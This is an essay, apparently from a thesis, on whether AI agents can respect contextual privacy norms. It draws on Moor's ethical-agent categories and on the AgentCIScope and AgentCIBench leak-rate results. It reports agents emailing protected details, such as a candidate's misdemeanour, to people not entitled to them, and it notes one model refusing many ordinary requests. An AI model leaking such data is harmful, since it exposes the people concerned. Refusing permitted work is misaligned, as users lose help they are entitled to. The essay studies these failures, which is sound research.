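Rules about purpose have a similar weakness. Many data protection codes let an organisation use personal data only for the purposes it has specified. Nissenbaum objects that the organisation chooses those purposes, so such a rule offers little protection unless something limits which purposes are legitimate. AT&T, for example, wanted companies to be free to describe their uses in categories as broad as "for marketing purposes". An agent that checked each use against such a description would approve almost any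 use of the data for advertising as fully compliant.

The best reply is that judging norms is not the agent's job. Legislatures, professional bodies and the public should decide what goes on a sick note. If an agent disobeyed every norm it judged unjust, nobody could rely on it, and it might reject good norms too. Writing a norm in logic also helps its critics. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, found a loophole in American financial law while putting it into logic. Nissenbaum would rely on experts in each context, such as health care, to find and formulate its norms. This is a convincing defence of how the agent should act, but it leaves the ethical judgement to people.

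### Ethical or only compliant

In 2009 Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, considered why explicit ethical agents are hard to build, and replied to each difficulty:

| Difficulty | Moor's reply |
|---|---|
| Machines lack consciousness | A chess program plays well without it, because it has the right information and processes it well |
| Machines lack free will | People need it to resist temptation, but designers can build machines that resist temptation anyway |
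| Ethics has no algorithm | People act ethically without one, and a machine could use an equivalent procedure |
| Nobody can hold a machine ethically responsible | People can repair or reprogram a machine that acts badly |
| Machines lack empathy | A database of human needs, and of the signs that reveal them, might compensate |
| Machines lack common sense | They might still do well enough in a limited set of situations |

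Moor thought the lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection. The canteen's question supports him, since anyone who knows why canteens ask about diets would see the exception at once. His comparison with chess is less convincing for privacy, because the rules of chess determine which facts matter, whereas Alice's agent may have to work that out itself.

People may also lie to the agent. Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that choosing correctly in a well-formed moral problem is necessary but not sufficient for moral behaviour, because people can deceive a morally sensitive agent. If a caller falsely claims to be an emergency doctor and Alice's agent believes him, it can reason correctly from Rule 4 and still send her diagnosis to a stranger.

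It is also doubtful whether an agent that cannot question its rules is ethical at all. Moor describes explicit ethical agents as having general principles that they adjust or interpret to fit different situations, which an agent with fixed predicates hardly does. He also thinks the best evidence of a machine's ethical competence is the quality of its justifications. Alice's agent can cite Rule 2 and two facts to explain why Acme cannot have the diagnosis, but it cannot explain why employers should not have health data unless somebody has stored an answer.

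Moor counts Asimov's fictional robots as explicit ethical agents, and their three laws are imprinted in their brains. His category therefore does not seem to require the ability to criticise one's own principles. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, requires much more and argues against Moor that the "weaker" kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all.

"Compliant" seems more accurate for Alice's agent. It reasons from ethical requirements, as it must under Moor's definition, but people exercised the ethical judgement when they wrote the rules. This is not necessarily a defect. Moor distinguishes whether a machine is competent to decide something from whether people should let it. Even if a robot might choose a person's next meal very well, she could justifiably want to choose it herself. Alice has at least as good a reason to decide for herself who learns her diagnosis.

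### Letting a model judge each case

A language model can supply much of the common-sense knowledge that Moor found missing in 2009. It could classify the canteen's question as harmless without a rule about canteens. In 2007, Moor had also allowed that an explicit ethical agent might only act as if it had general principles, so a model that produced good judgements could perhaps qualify even if nobody had written rules for it.

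Early tests of this ability were fairly simple. ConfAIde (2024) used single prompts, and PrivacyLens (2024) used short stories and records of an agent's work, followed by questions or one final action. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead give agents whole tasks to carry out in applications such as email, calendars and Slack. They built their benchmark, AgentCIScope, in five steps:

1. A language model turns a privacy case, taken from an earlier benchmark or generated from a law, into a "contract". This lists the task, the people involved, the items that must not reach certain people and the items that the agent may use.
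2. Automatic checks remove doubtful contracts. Each protected item must belong to one of 39 types, and the text of a law or regulation must prohibit the disclosure. A model also plays three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and all three must object. The permitted items must be enough to complete the task.
3. A model fills the applications with invented data that include both kinds of item.
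4. A model rewrites the instruction to make oversharing more tempting, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. The instruction may not ask for a protected item explicitly.
5. A trial agent that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol attempts each task, and the researchers keep only the tasks in which it leaks something.

The agents under test never see the contract or the law, so they must judge for themselves what is appropriate. In one task, Maya, a recruiting coordinator, asks her agent to send Ethan, a manager, an update on job candidates. Her files contain a note that one candidate, Julian, has disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. Ethan is allowed to know about Julian's progress and qualifications but not about his background check. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included the note in its email.

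Maya had asked for the source wording of any context "that affects where someone stands". A pending background check arguably affects where a candidate stands, so she had come close to asking for the note. A careful human assistant might have checked with her first.

The researchers ran 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. Each combination attempted 936 tasks five times. A task counts as leaked if at least one protected item reaches a prohibited destination:

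| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
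| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | Google ADK | 95.5% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Google ADK | 98.2% | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google ADK | 99.3% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Every agent completed nearly all its tasks, so competence at office work is weak evidence of discretion. Both the model and the framework affect how often an agent leaks information. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code.

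These figures do not show how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks that one agent had already failed and wrote the instructions to encourage oversharing. The comparison between agents is more informative than the rates.

Leak rates also varied widely with the kind of information. On average, agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the protected credit card details and 29.4 per cent of the social security numbers, but 76.5 per cent of the booking details and 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences. They most often broke FERPA, the American law on education records, and also had high violation rates for broad GDPR provisions on processing personal data. They broke rules on health and credit data less often. Agents seem to protect information much better when it looks sensitive in any setting than when its sensitivity depends on who receives it, which is the kind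 of case contextual integrity is mainly about.

Some of these leaks may have been reasonable disclosures. A human annotator checked the contracts for 50 tasks and agreed that 94.3 per cent of the protected items deserved protection. One of the disagreements concerned personal preferences, the type of information leaked most often. The annotator thought it would be appropriate for hotel staff to receive some preferences, because this would help the staff give better service.

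### Adding a few principles

AgentCIBench, an earlier benchmark, tests whether general guidance helps. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office shopping list. Each agent received the contents of a user's applications as text and wrote the final message, which had to include certain items and leave out others.

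On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9 per cent of the scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. The rates ranged from 13.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's rate of 18.8 per cent is low partly because it refused 41.9 per cent of the requests. It leaked in 32.4 per cent of the tasks it attempted. An automatic search had selected scenarios that were likely to cause leaks, so these rates are not estimates of how often the agents leak in ordinary use.

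The researchers also let Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate the applications. Opus leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output, and Sonnet in 8 of 10. In one run, the user asked Opus to check a to-do list and send Nora a status update with the remaining tasks. None of the 12 tasks was done, so Opus sent her all of them, including personal items about a vet and a dry-cleaner. The benchmark counts this as a leak, although many people would read the request as Opus did. Goel and Gurevych accept that judgements about which information flows are appropriate may vary between cultures, organisations and users.

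They then added short instructions for three of the models, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The rates below cover only tasks that the agents did not refuse:

| Added instruction | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| None | 51.7% |
| Read only the fields that the task requires, and leave out neighbouring content | 19.0% |
| Name the recipient and the norms that apply to them before writing | 16.2% |
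| Follow four principles, including necessity and appropriateness for the recipient | 15.8% |

The agents also included the required information more often, so they did not reduce leakage merely by withholding more. A separate model that removed items from finished drafts without knowing the task cut leakage across all scenarios from 37.7 to 10.2 per cent, but it also cut the share of messages with all the required information from 63.3 to 22.5 per cent.

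This result supports giving a model principles and letting it interpret them. "Necessary" and "appropriate" are hard to turn into predicates because of their open texture, yet the models applied them well enough to cut leakage by more than two-thirds. But the models still leaked information in about one task in six, which is far too often for information like Alice's diagnosis, even in a test designed to be difficult.

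### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A wrong rule produces the same error whenever its conditions hold. PriGuard's rule about combining posts, for example, raises the same kind of false alarm for every user. But someone reading the rule can find the fault and add the missing condition.

A model may handle a request correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. With Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, about a fifth of the tasks that did not leak in the first run leaked in one of the next four. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share was nearly two-fifths. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle the same task safely again. The models that labelled documents in Thornton and colleagues' study were also inconsistent between runs.

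Chance explains only part of a model's errors. Opus 5 leaked at least once in 46 per cent of the tasks. If every task had carried the same independent 32.5 per cent risk in each run, that figure would have been about 86 per cent, so some tasks must be much riskier than others. A developer can find these tasks by testing, but has no single rule to inspect and correct.

ARIEL's rules predicted users' decisions only slightly better than ordinary prompting did on the same requests, so accuracy may not be a strong reason to prefer either approach for familiar requests. The case for models is stronger when a request is unlike anything the rule writer foresaw. Particularism is therefore the weakest of the four arguments against models. A model doesn't need a complete list of exceptions, and it can treat the same consideration differently in different cases. However, the benchmarks show that it often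 does so badly, for example when a request for completeness leads it to include private details.

Open texture, the inexactness of words such as "needs", remains a problem even when a model interprets them. A model can decide whether Dr Khan needs the diagnosis to treat a cut foot, but it may decide differently the next time. A fixed definition might be arbitrary, but it would at least give the same result for two patients with the same injury.

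Changing norms affect models too, because their training data come from the past. Nobody can look up the norm about classmates in a trained model, check its date and replace it. Alice can describe the new norm in the model's instructions, but then she is relying on a written rule again and has to notice the change herself.

A model has the advantage that it can produce arguments against an unjust norm as well as apply it. Neither AgentCIScope nor AgentCIBench tests whether a model would act on those arguments, or addresses whether anyone should want it to. AgentCIScope derives its correct answers partly from existing laws, and AgentCIBench uses labels written for each scenario. AgentCIScope would record a leak even if an agent disclosed a protected item because the law protecting it was unjust. A perfect score would therefore show that an agent complied with the norms in the test, but not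 whether it could judge them.
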